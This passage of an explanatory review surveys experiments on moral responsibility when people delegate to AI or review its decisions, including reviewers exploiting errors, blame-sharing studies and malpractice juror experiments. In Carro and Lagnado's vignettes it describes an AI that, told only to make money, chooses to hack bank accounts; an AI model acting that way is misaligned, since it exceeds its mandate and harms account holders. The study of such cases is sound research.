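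People who involved ChatGPT gave the recipient significantly less. Tontrup and Sprigman found that people with a generous disposition were *more* likely to involve it, so the difference is probably not due to selfish people being more likely to use it. If generous people give less than others once they have involved an AI, a plausible explanation is that involving it gives them an excuse to be less generous.

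It also fits the self-image account of the hidden-payoff game. Someone who feels no discomfort about keeping the money gains nothing from an excuse and has no reason to wait for one, but someone who feels uncomfortable may think it worth the wait. Participants who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it, as one would expect if they were using it to share the blame.

Tontrup and Sprigman also ran a version in which an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same procedure. This helps separate the effect of an apparent agent from the effect of merely adding a step. No version used a human intermediary, so the experiment doesn't show whether ChatGPT is a better excuse than a person would be.

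### One standard for oneself and another for others

People might also use AI as an excuse after the event. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three vignette studies with 1,259 people that tested whether people excuse themselves in this way more readily than they excuse others.

In one study, participants imagined that either they or a stranger called Alex had put a self-driving Tesla into "Assertive" mode, and that the car had then hit a pedestrian. They rated the driver from −50 (very bad or blameworthy) to 50. Participants rated themselves −32.6 on average and Alex −36.0. Those who imagined themselves as the driver also rated the car as more of an agent, at 3.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.5. Dong and Bocian take this as a sign that people assign more responsibility to AI when judging themselves. But they asked about things such as how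 well the car could sense its surroundings, and a person can think that a car senses a lot without holding it responsible for a crash.

Another of their studies used Delphi, an AI system that gave moral advice. Delphi called an $8/$2 split of $10 either ethical or unethical, and one person then kept $8 and gave a partner $2.

| Average rating of the selfish choice | Participant imagined making it | Stranger made it |
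|---|---|---|
| Delphi called it ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Delphi called it unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

Participants were more lenient with themselves than with a stranger when they had Delphi's approval, and harsher with themselves when they had gone against its advice. We'd expect this if people accept an AI's approval as an excuse for themselves but not for others.

The right-hand column is odd, though, because participants judged the stranger *more* harshly for following Delphi's advice than for ignoring it. If they had only refused to accept the advice as an excuse, their two ratings of the stranger should have been about the same. Perhaps they resented someone who seemed to be using a machine to avoid blame, but the study did not test this. It also had no human adviser, so the double standard may have little to do with AI. And nobody had really taken any money or hit anyone; people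 might be more or less forgiving of themselves if they had.

### Why the results differ

These experiments seem to disagree about whether machines make good excuses, largely because they compare the machine with different things.

| What people handed over | Machine compared with a person | Machine compared with acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| One of two choices in a dictator game | No clear difference in responsibility, guilt or selfish choices | About 16 points less felt responsibility out of 100; no significant difference in choices |
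| Die-roll reports, in plain words | No clear difference in requests for cheating | About 25% asked for cheating, compared with 5% who cheated in the earlier experiments |
| Die-roll reports, by setting a goal | Not tested | 15% honest instead of 95% |
| A real or hypothetical donation | 27.8% delegated instead of 18.3% | Not tested |

Only the donation experiment found much difference between a machine and a person. The comparisons between using a machine and acting alone all point towards less responsibility or less honesty with the machine, although the effect on choices in the dictator game could be due to chance. For an insurer whose employees used to decide claims alone, the comparison with acting alone is more useful, because those employees had neither a machine nor a colleague to blame.

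How much of the decision people hand over probably matters too. Kirchkamp and Strobel's dictators still had to choose between a fair and a selfish option, and choosing the fair one guaranteed a fair outcome whatever the computer did. Hüholt and Szech's delegators did not have to choose a charity. People can more easily feel that a decision belongs to someone or something else when they have not made any part of it.

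People also have a different reason to delegate when they can profit from it. Participants who controlled die-roll reports could earn up to 25 cents more by cheating, so they had a reason to want an excuse. The donors would have needed one only for not wanting to decide. People might well delegate more readily to an AI that could also earn them money, but the donation experiment can't show that.

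Vague instructions probably have the largest effect. Three quarters of participants stayed honest when cheating required them to state a dishonest rule, but few asked for full accuracy when they could set a goal instead. Kirchkamp and Strobel left to future research a version of their game in which the dictators cannot predict the computer's behaviour, and it would be useful to run it. If more dictators then chose selfishly, it would suggest that people were exploiting the machine's unpredictability rather than just sharing a decision with it.

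### Delegators are not reviewers

None of the people who made real decisions in these experiments reviewed a machine's output. The dictators chose without seeing what the computer had chosen, the die-roll participants gave their instructions before the machine reported anything, and the donors agreed never to learn the result. A reviewer sees the machine's output before it takes effect and usually has no say in whether to use the machine.

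The insurer's manager is in a position more like theirs. Suppose he can either set the claims system to "reduce spending" or write a list of treatments to refuse. If he behaves like the people with the dial, he will accept wrongful refusals that result from the vague goal but would hesitate to list them himself. He could then truthfully say he never told anyone to refuse a scan to a patient with chest pain. Requiring him to write down which claims the system should refuse, and why, might restrain him more than having someone check the refusals afterwards.

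The evidence could point either way for the employee. She acts last, and Bartling and Fischbacher found that people mainly punish whoever makes the final choice, so she may feel less protected from blame than someone who delegates the whole decision. But she starts with someone else's recommendation, and can tell herself that she only declined to interfere. Dong and Bocian's scenario with Delphi comes closest to her situation, since a person in it hears from an AI and then decides, but their participants only imagined it. Krügel and colleagues ran a better test, which gave people real power to correct a machine's decision and something to gain by leaving it alone.

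## Experiments with people who review AI decisions

In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) compared an arrangement in which a machine could correct a person's decision with one in which a person could correct a machine's. When people decided first, they made similar decisions whether a machine or another person could correct them. When the machine decided first, people took advantage of its bad decisions instead of correcting them.

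Greed alone could produce this result, even though it looks like moral wiggle room. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine takes money from a stranger and gives it to a reviewer, and that 60 out of 100 reviewers let this stand. If 60 out of 100 people would also have taken the money themselves, the machine didn't make anyone more selfish. If only 35 would have, the other 25 kept the money only because the machine had already taken it. The stranger loses the money in both cases, but the remedies differ. Choosing more honest reviewers would help in the first case, while in the second the same people would behave better if they had to make the decision themselves.

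Krügel and colleagues favour that second remedy, in which the person decides and the machine corrects. At the insurer, the employee would rule on each claim, and the system would then flag any rulings that looked wrong. She could no longer use a recommendation as an excuse, but the system would save her little time.

A less cynical explanation is that reviewers assume the machine has a good reason for its decisions. In an earlier study of ethical advice from AI, Uhl, Krügel and Ostermaier found that people trust such advice too much. A reviewer who profits from a machine's decision and also trusts the machine may not notice whether self-interest or trust is stopping her from correcting the decision.

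### How much choice it takes to feel responsible

A reviewer who lets a bad decision stand can tell herself that she didn't make it. The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* tested how much choice people need before they feel responsible for an outcome. Its 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system had greyed out up to five of the actions, so each participant could choose from six, four, two or one.

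The right action was always available in the first nine flights. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were for it. Those with only one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups.

Participants with one action also made the best decisions, since the only action they could select was the right one. Surprisingly, people with two actions did no better than people with six, even though guessing would have been right half the time with two actions and a sixth of the time with six. The AI removed the worst actions first, so it probably removed ones that few people would have chosen anyway.

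Nobody could have prevented the last crash. Participants with six actions didn't know they were as helpless as those with one, and they felt more responsible. Their ratings followed the appearance of a choice rather than any power to save the drone. The researchers conclude instead that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but that fits the first nine flights better than the one participants rated.

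The researchers do warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which give a reviewer options but no real decision to make. For example, an AI might offer one suitable action and one plainly unsuitable one. The researchers think that this is not effective oversight and that it would be unreasonable to hold the reviewer responsible. Results from the last flight suggest that she might hold herself responsible anyway. An insurance employee whose overrides are quietly reversed could feel guilty about refusals she had no power to stop, and might then accept the blame if her employer put it on her.

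It is less clear whether participants with one action shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI did not change with the number of actions, but the results section reports a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six. If participants with one action blamed the AI more, responsibility moved from the person to the machine; otherwise, some of it disappeared, as it did among Kirchkamp and Strobel's dictators.

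The participants also had no reason to want a crash. The experiment shows how people respond to losing control, but someone who profits from a bad outcome may find it easier to feel that she had no choice.

### Discretion and prejudice

Reviewers who do have a real choice may use it to favour the people they like. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied this for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan.

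The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or played a lending game. Recruiters earned more if the applicant they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned whatever their borrower had chosen to pay back. A hired applicant received about €4.30, so the professionals' choices also affected what other people earned.

About a third of the professionals chose without AI grades. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

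Professionals who chose alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians. The warning evidently did not stop the AI from influencing people, and professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

They did not follow either very closely, though. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendation. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), omits the 55% figure, so a reader could easily think that the professionals followed the AI closely. Gaudeul and colleagues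 conclude that they were averse to algorithms rather than subject to automation bias.

The researchers also conclude that reviewers overrode the fair AI to choose the kinds of applicant they preferred. Before the task, the professionals had said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they favoured. These answers helped to predict their choices, so discretion let prejudice into the decisions.

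Having an AI did not give reviewers more cover to act on that prejudice. Their preferences had the same influence in all three groups. If the AI had provided cover, preferences should have counted for more when people had an AI than when they chose alone, because a reviewer could have cited the AI when it agreed with her and her professional judgement when it didn't.

This is some of the better evidence against moral wiggle room in review, but it has limits. Stated preferences are a rough measure, since 51% of the professionals said they preferred male applicants, yet those who chose alone favoured women. The professionals also had little need for an excuse, because nobody was going to question their choices.

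The follow-up interviews point to another possible excuse, deference to one's employer. The thirteen professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing the company and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When its interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is, but it would suit an insurer that wanted few overrides.

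In another experiment, people making hiring decisions followed a biased AI more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI models that preferred applicants of particular races. The trade publication HRD reports in *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that people's decisions mirrored the AI's bias, and that the bias fell by only 13% when they first took a test designed to reveal subconscious prejudice. The test included no information about the applicants, so some participants could apparently have resisted the AI a little more than they did.

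### Whether reviewers can spot the errors

A reviewer can't be accused of exploiting an error she didn't recognise. The In-Mind review essay *Human oversight of AI* explains why errors are so hard to recognise, using the example of an AI system that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. The essay's question is how often the doctors could tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

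If there are only two possible diagnoses, and the doctor and the system make their mistakes independently, they disagree in roughly 26 of every 100 cases. The system is right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in eight. A doctor who overrides the system whenever they disagree gets no benefit from it and is right 80% of the time. She improves on the system only if she can pick out cases where she is more likely than it is to be right. Even a conscientious doctor with no wish to excuse herself can therefore make a good system's decisions less accurate, and In-Mind reports that human involvement tends to reduce the accuracy of AI-based decisions.

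Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran an online experiment with 292 people. Participants made predictions and could take a recommendation from an algorithm or from an equally accurate person. They preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and this rose by seven percentage points if they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and the option to adjust made the final decisions less accurate.

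None of these participants had an obvious reason to let a bad prediction stand, so those who did were most likely unable to correct it. Perhaps the cases the algorithm got wrong were also the hardest for people. The result is still a problem for an employer who adds a review step to make a system acceptable, because that step can increase both the use of the system and the number of mistakes.

People may also know that a system makes mistakes without knowing which outputs are wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with biased advice from an AI. Afterwards, 93% of warned participants and 81.6% of unwarned participants said they had noticed errors. Participants who accepted more of the biased advice also tended to find the AI more helpful. They may have been sincerely misled, but someone looking for an excuse to follow the AI would probably also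 call it helpful.

Two studies of people at work are more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined decisions by staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They may have had information about the family that the score left out. The doctor in In-Mind's example would also do better if she had information that the system lacked.

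The other is a field experiment by Tian Lu with loan officers. According to Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically rather than accept them automatically. Encouragement contains no information about a borrower, so these officers must have been able to catch more errors than they normally did. They may have held back because they thought their employer wanted them to agree with the AI, not necessarily because they were selfish.

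### Errors in plain view

Making the error obvious is one way to rule out inability. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was. The researchers told some teachers that the proposed mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

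When the proposed mark was too low, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had proposed the mark. Their marks were on average 1.6 points away from the fair mark with the AI label and 1.4 points away with the colleague label. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made this distance 22% larger, based on a regression that estimates the difference at 0.3 points. The plain averages differ by 0.2 points, or 14%. When the proposed mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

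The error was three points in every case, and teachers left nearly half of it uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had made it. Most of the failure to correct therefore had nothing to do with AI. Some of it may not have been a failure, since a teacher can reasonably think one answer deserves more weight than another. But that applies equally to both labels, so it can't explain the difference between them.

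Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of that difference to teachers' belief that the AI was capable and responsible. But they also found that teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. A simpler possibility is that when an AI is strict, teachers expect there to be a reason, such as an error that a kinder person would overlook.

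A wrongful refusal is more like a harsh mark than a lenient one, because the claimant or student gets less than she deserves. If insurance reviewers behave like these teachers, they will be slower to correct errors that hurt patients than errors that cost the insurer money. No real student received a low mark, though, and the teachers had nothing to gain from giving one, so their behaviour shows that people can leave a visible error in place without being selfish.

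### Telling inability from self-interest

To show that a reviewer leaves errors uncorrected because they benefit her, an experiment needs a different design. Suppose a machine divides money between a reviewer and a stranger. Its mistakes favour each of them equally often, and both kinds are equally easy to spot. If the reviewer corrects half of each kind, she is probably missing the rest. If she corrects 80% of the mistakes that cost her money but only 30% of those that gain her money, she can evidently spot most mistakes, and self-interest explains the difference much better than a failure to notice them.

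Even a reviewer who acts out of self-interest might not be using the machine as moral wiggle room, because she might have taken the money just as readily without it. To test this, researchers would need a second group that divides the money from scratch. A third group could review divisions made by people, to see whether a machine is a better excuse than another person. Paying some reviewers afterwards to point out every mistake they can find would also help, because a reviewer who identifies an error she had approved must have been able to see it.

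Nobody in the experiments on accuracy gained from a particular kind of mistake, so those experiments can't compare people who had such a motive with people who didn't. Krügel and colleagues' reviewers could gain, which makes their study a more relevant test of motive. Gaudeul and colleagues compared reviewers with people who decided alone, so their study can separate a reviewer's prejudice from any use of the AI as an excuse.

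These comparisons are seldom possible outside an experiment. A manager can see from a file that an employee approved a wrongful refusal, but not what the employee would have decided without the AI's recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that people may also disagree about the correct decision, for example because they have competing ideas of fairness in hiring. They think expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove that automation bias occurred.

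### Gain, a real victim and outside blame

In the insurer's review step, somebody could also blame the reviewer later. No experiment seems to combine a reviewer who can gain from a bad decision, a real victim and a penalty from outside. Gaudeul and colleagues' study came fairly close, since the professionals in it earned money from their choices and rejected applicants went without, but nobody could punish the professionals.

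In the closest experiment with all three, an AI advises and a person decides. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, gave 60 people a choice between taking £4 for themselves and taking £2.40 while a carbon-offset charity received £1.60. Some first read advice to be selfish or to be generous, written by either a person or GPT-4. A representative American sample of 633 people then decided how much of their own money to spend on punishing each kind of choice, with every penny they spent taking three pennies from the decision-maker.

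| What the decision-maker did | Average fine |
|---|---|
| Took the £4 without advice | 65p |
| Took the £4 after advice to be selfish | 52p |
| Took the £4 after advice to be generous | 73p |

Advice to be selfish reduced the fine by a fifth, whether a person or an AI had written it. The comparison was fair because every punisher judged both sources and the sample was large enough to detect quite a small difference between them.

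Even after punishment, selfish decision-makers earned more than generous ones, by about £1.18 without advice and £1.35 with advice to be selfish. These figures allow for the small amounts that generous decision-makers also lost to punishers, about 23p without advice and 27p if they had gone against advice to be selfish. Having the advice as an excuse added about 16p to the gain from selfishness, so most of the temptation came from the money itself.

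The extra fine for generous people who ignored selfish advice is small but odd, because they had rejected bad advice and done the decent thing. McLaughlin and Spiess's judge, by contrast, faces an extra penalty for going against a recommendation only when her decision turns out badly.

The experiment doesn't show whether the prospect of a smaller fine made anyone more selfish, because Leib and colleagues collected the 60 decisions only so that the punishments would be real. The decision-makers also had to choose an option themselves, whereas a reviewer on the loop can profit by doing nothing. People might punish her less for that.

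Punishers also rated how responsibility should be divided between the decision-maker and the adviser. They held selfish decision-makers who had followed an AI more responsible than those who had followed a person, but did not fine them more.

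## How observers divide blame between people and AI

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers noticed that Lufthansa, its main rival on German domestic routes, had become much more expensive. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, which it said had responded to higher demand. The president of Germany's competition authority answered that companies "can't hide behind algorithms". Whether they can is partly an empirical question, because it depends on whether people blame a company less when an algorithm sets its prices.

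### Judging someone who delegated

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with real payments. They had 149 people at a German university solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. For about half of them the agent was another person in the session, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did. A computer picked one puzzle at random, and the other participant got the bonus only if the answer to that puzzle was right.

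The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. Evaluators chose an amount for every possible case without knowing which one had happened.

| Average change in pay after a wrong answer | Decision-maker's own answer | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent was a person | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Agent was a machine | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

On average, evaluators rewarded people even for failing. They gave 44 cents more to someone who had delegated to a machine that failed than to someone who had failed personally, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to another person made almost no difference to the reward. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can get rid of blame more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

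The evidence for that comparison is weaker than it sounds. Feier and colleagues compared delegating to each kind of agent with doing the work oneself, but did not test the difference between the two kinds of agent. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that a difference as large as the one between €1.30 and €0.83 would arise by chance about one time in five. Evaluators also gave machine delegators 32 cents more after a *right* answer, although this difference was not significant. They may simply have approved of using the machine, regardless of the result.

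Delegators did not clearly take advantage of this leniency. When the agent was a machine, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, and the difference could easily be chance. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which was good for the person whose bonus was at stake. However, the only thing they could gain by delegating was the evaluator's goodwill. Someone who could make money from a machine's bad decision would have a stronger reason to exploit the leniency.

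### Sharing a mistake with an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four vignette studies with 1,801 people, a bank employee handled loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation found the team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants. Participants then divided responsibility between the two teammates using a slider from 0 to 100.

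Participants put more of the blame on an employee when the employee's teammate was an AI than when it was a human. In one study, where the team had falsified clients' financial information, the employee's share was about 65 points with an AI teammate and 51 with a human one. Across the studies, the difference ranged from 7 to about 14 points (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, which is small to fairly large). It also appeared when participants imagined being the employee. They blamed themselves less than they blamed a stranger, but the gap was about the same with a human teammate as with an AI, so the double standard that Dong and Bocian found may not be specific to AI.

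Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to *perceived autonomy*. People think that an AI acts within limits set by others, so they see the employee as the one with a real choice. In the study that measured autonomy ratings, they statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect, whereas ratings of how much of a mind the AI had did not explain it. But participants rated autonomy just after responsibility, on similar sliders, so those who had already blamed the employee may have rated her as more autonomous for that reason.

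Nyilasy and colleagues argue that participants should have split responsibility evenly, because the story gave no reason to blame either teammate. Their argument holds only if an AI can bear blame. Participants who shared Matthias's view that it can't should have assigned all 100 points to the employee or refused to answer. On that view, it is surprising that participants assigned the AI about 35 points.

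The slider also left out the manager, the bank and the company that built the system. A participant who mostly blamed the bank still had to choose between the employee and the AI. The studies therefore show how people divide responsibility within the team, but not how much they would assign to the team as a whole.

### More blame and less blame at once

These two results are compatible, partly because Feier and colleagues' delegators handed over the whole task, while the bank employee kept working alongside the AI. The studies also made different comparisons. The delegators were judged less harshly than people who had failed by themselves, while the employee was judged more harshly than someone who shared a failure with a colleague.

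The same opinions can look like more blame or less, depending on how researchers measure them. In an invented example, people rate an employee's blame at 60 out of 100 when she shares responsibility for a mistake with a colleague, whom they also rate at 60. When she shares it with an AI, they rate her at 50 and the AI at 30. On separate scales, her blame is ten points lower with the AI. On a single slider that divides the blame between the two, her share rises from 50% to 62.5%. The separate ratings are a better guide to how angry people will be with her, while the slider is more useful for dividing a fixed bill for damages.

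In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) used separate scales, from −100 to 100, to measure how responsible participants held a driver and an AI assistant. In their vignettes, the assistant gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 388 participants who read that the car had crashed rated the driver 28 points less responsible, and the assistant 47 points more responsible, if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive. They still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant. They gave these ratings while agreeing that the assistant was just a tool.

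Another 358 people read that the driver had avoided the crash. They gave him 43 points less credit when the assistant was active, a larger drop than the 28-point reduction in blame when he crashed.

Longin and colleagues then gave 194 other people the crash story with an ordinary warning device in place of the AI. Participants no longer shifted responsibility to the device, and the researchers conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with mechanical tools. But participants rated the driver 17 points less responsible when the device was active. This fall was not significant in the main statistical test, though the confidence interval for the simple difference in averages excludes zero. Chance could also explain the difference between this fall and the 28-point fall with the AI assistant. Calling a device "AI" clearly makes people hold it more responsible, but they may not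 hold the driver much less responsible than they would with any other working alarm.

### Harmless goals and illegal means

Studies that vary an AI's autonomy give better evidence that autonomy explains how people divide blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied it in stories about a theft from bank accounts. In some, a person told an AI to make money by hacking the accounts. In others, the person only told it to make money, and the AI chose to hack the accounts. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking. About 50 to 80 people judged each version, rating the person and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

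| | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person orders the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI orders the person to hack | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

Judgments about who *caused* the theft followed the same pattern. Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the crime, or on the person if both had knowingly taken part. Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the method hardly changed the ratings. Participants also blamed a human more than an AI for the same conduct, giving 94 points of blame to a person who chose to hack and 74 to an AI that did so. They may have been judging the agent rather than the act. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), 513 people thought it about equally wrong for an employee, a company or a robot to pollute groundwater,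 but according to Carro and Lagnado they blamed the robot less.

The first two rows matter most for moral wiggle room. The user's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the request for money left out the method. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when they can give a machine a vague goal, and a vague goal also seems to make observers more lenient.

Much of that leniency is fair, since a user who asks an AI to make money may have no reason to expect a crime. A user is more suspect if he keeps the goal vague *because* he expects the AI to do something wrong. The insurer's manager would be such a user if he had read the report on wrongful refusals and then set the system to "reduce spending". Carro and Lagnado did not test this case. If observers rated him at 50 as well, he would escape blame he deserves.

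Carro and Lagnado's participants also blamed the user less when the story included other parties. One version added a developer who had skipped the security tests. Blame for the user fell, even though the user in this version had also left the AI unsupervised, and ratings of the AI barely changed. In another version, the AI consisted of a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing differently.

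Participants could have given everyone 100, so the scales did not force this drop. But Carro and Lagnado recruited separate groups for these later versions, and those participants were about eight years older on average than the people who read the original story, so some of the drop may come from differences between the groups. If the effect is real, an insurer could look less guilty just by describing its claims system as a series of components from different suppliers.

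### A nurse and a fatal triage error

None of these people was reviewing an AI's decisions one at a time. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised paper for a 2026 conference, studies a role closer to this. Its two experiments used a scenario in which a hospital's AI system wrongly classified an incoming patient as low priority, and the patient died. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

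In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse either had to authorise each decision (in the loop), could intervene (on the loop), or was out of the loop. Her position made no difference to ratings of the AI. Ratings of the nurse were very similar whether she was in or on the loop, but both differed from her ratings when she was out of the loop by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed when she was out of the loop, by at least 0.73 standard deviations. Presumably people then blamed the nurse less and the IT staff and board more.

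With fewer than 90 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between being in the loop and being on it. Still, the result suggests that if the insurer moved its employee from in the loop to on the loop, observers might blame her just as much for missing a mistake, even though she would have less chance of catching it.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse barely changed. The paper calls this shift pronounced, although it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. Participants noticed that others had set up a bad system but did not blame the nurse any less for it, which is the pattern a moral crumple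 zone would produce.

This is not quite proof, because the experiments varied the nurse's formal position and the quality of the system, but not how long she had for each patient or what she could see. Observers might have excused the nurse if the story had said she had 72 seconds per case. They were also thinking about the hospital board because the story named it and they had to rate it. A newspaper reader who learns only that a nurse approved the wrong decision has no prompt to consider the board, so vignettes may well underestimate the operator's share of the blame.

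### Mock jurors and doctors

Several experiments have asked members of the public to decide, as jurors would, whether a doctor who used AI is liable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the patient sued.

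| What participants heard about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and here is how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | nearly 75% |

A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning therefore receives more blame than one who had no AI. That is partly fair, because the warning gave him a reason to look again. But participants judged only a case in which the AI was right, and didn't see the false alarms he may have been right to dismiss on other days.

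Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks that people see AI as magic and become more sympathetic to doctors who contradict it once they hear that it makes mistakes. This doesn't explain the fall from 50% to 33%, because the radiologist agreed with the AI in those two versions. The error rate may instead have helped him because, if an AI rarely misses a bleed, one that it did miss was probably hard to see.

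The extra blame could push doctors to follow AI too readily, because under the override formula a reviewer compares the blame for the two possible mistakes. The study doesn't report how often jurors would side against a radiologist who reported a bleed that wasn't there, but suppose it were 10% of the time. Ignoring effort, if he cared only about verdicts, he would dismiss the AI's warning only if he were more than 88% sure it was wrong, since 75 ÷ (75 + 10) is 0.88. If jurors treated him only as harshly as a radiologist without AI, the threshold would be 85%. If they sided against him for a false alarm 30% of the time instead of 10%, the AI would raise the threshold from 65% to 71%. The penalty for contradicting the AI therefore matters, but he would be cautious even without it because missing a bleed is already much worse for him than a false alarm.

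A doctor may also choose a treatment that the AI advised against. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied how 2,000 American adults judged doctors who followed or rejected AI advice, because legal scholars had worried that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would be more likely to lose in court. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and also ran it in Germany, where court-appointed experts have far more influence than lay jurors. In each version of the scenario, a cancer patient was harmed after a doctor gave a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, either following the AI's advice or going against it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably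 careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| What the doctor did | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Tacconelli and colleagues mostly compare doctors who accepted advice with doctors who rejected the same advice. They find that rejecting advice to give the standard dose looks less reasonable than accepting it, but when the advice is nonstandard, whether doctors accept or reject it makes little difference. However, a doctor who rejects the advice also gives a different dose, so this comparison mixes the effect of the AI with that of the treatment.

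Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's support. Among Americans, that support improved a doctor's rating by 0.42 points for either dose. German doctors gave it more weight when the dose was nonstandard (0.76 points) than when it was standard (0.24, which was not significant). German adults gave it hardly any weight for the nonstandard dose. At least in the American sample, an AI's agreement gives a doctor some protection even when the treatment is unusual and harms the patient. The differences are small, though, and every average is above the middle of the scale. Nearly half of the American participants failed an attention check or didn't finish, so those who remained may have read the case more carefully than most people would.

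How the doctor worked also affects jurors' judgments. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist in a hypothetical malpractice case. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% held the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it twice. Nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI also misses the problem, according to the trade publication AJMC (2026).

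The second reading didn't help the patient, because the radiologist still got the scan wrong. Jurors may reasonably have taken it as a sign of care, but a hospital could also require second readings mainly because they look good in court. They also take time, and saving time is a main reason to buy the AI. A radiologist whose employer allows only one reading per scan can't get this protection from blame, and the jurors in these experiments judged the radiologist, not the employer.

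## What happened in deployed systems

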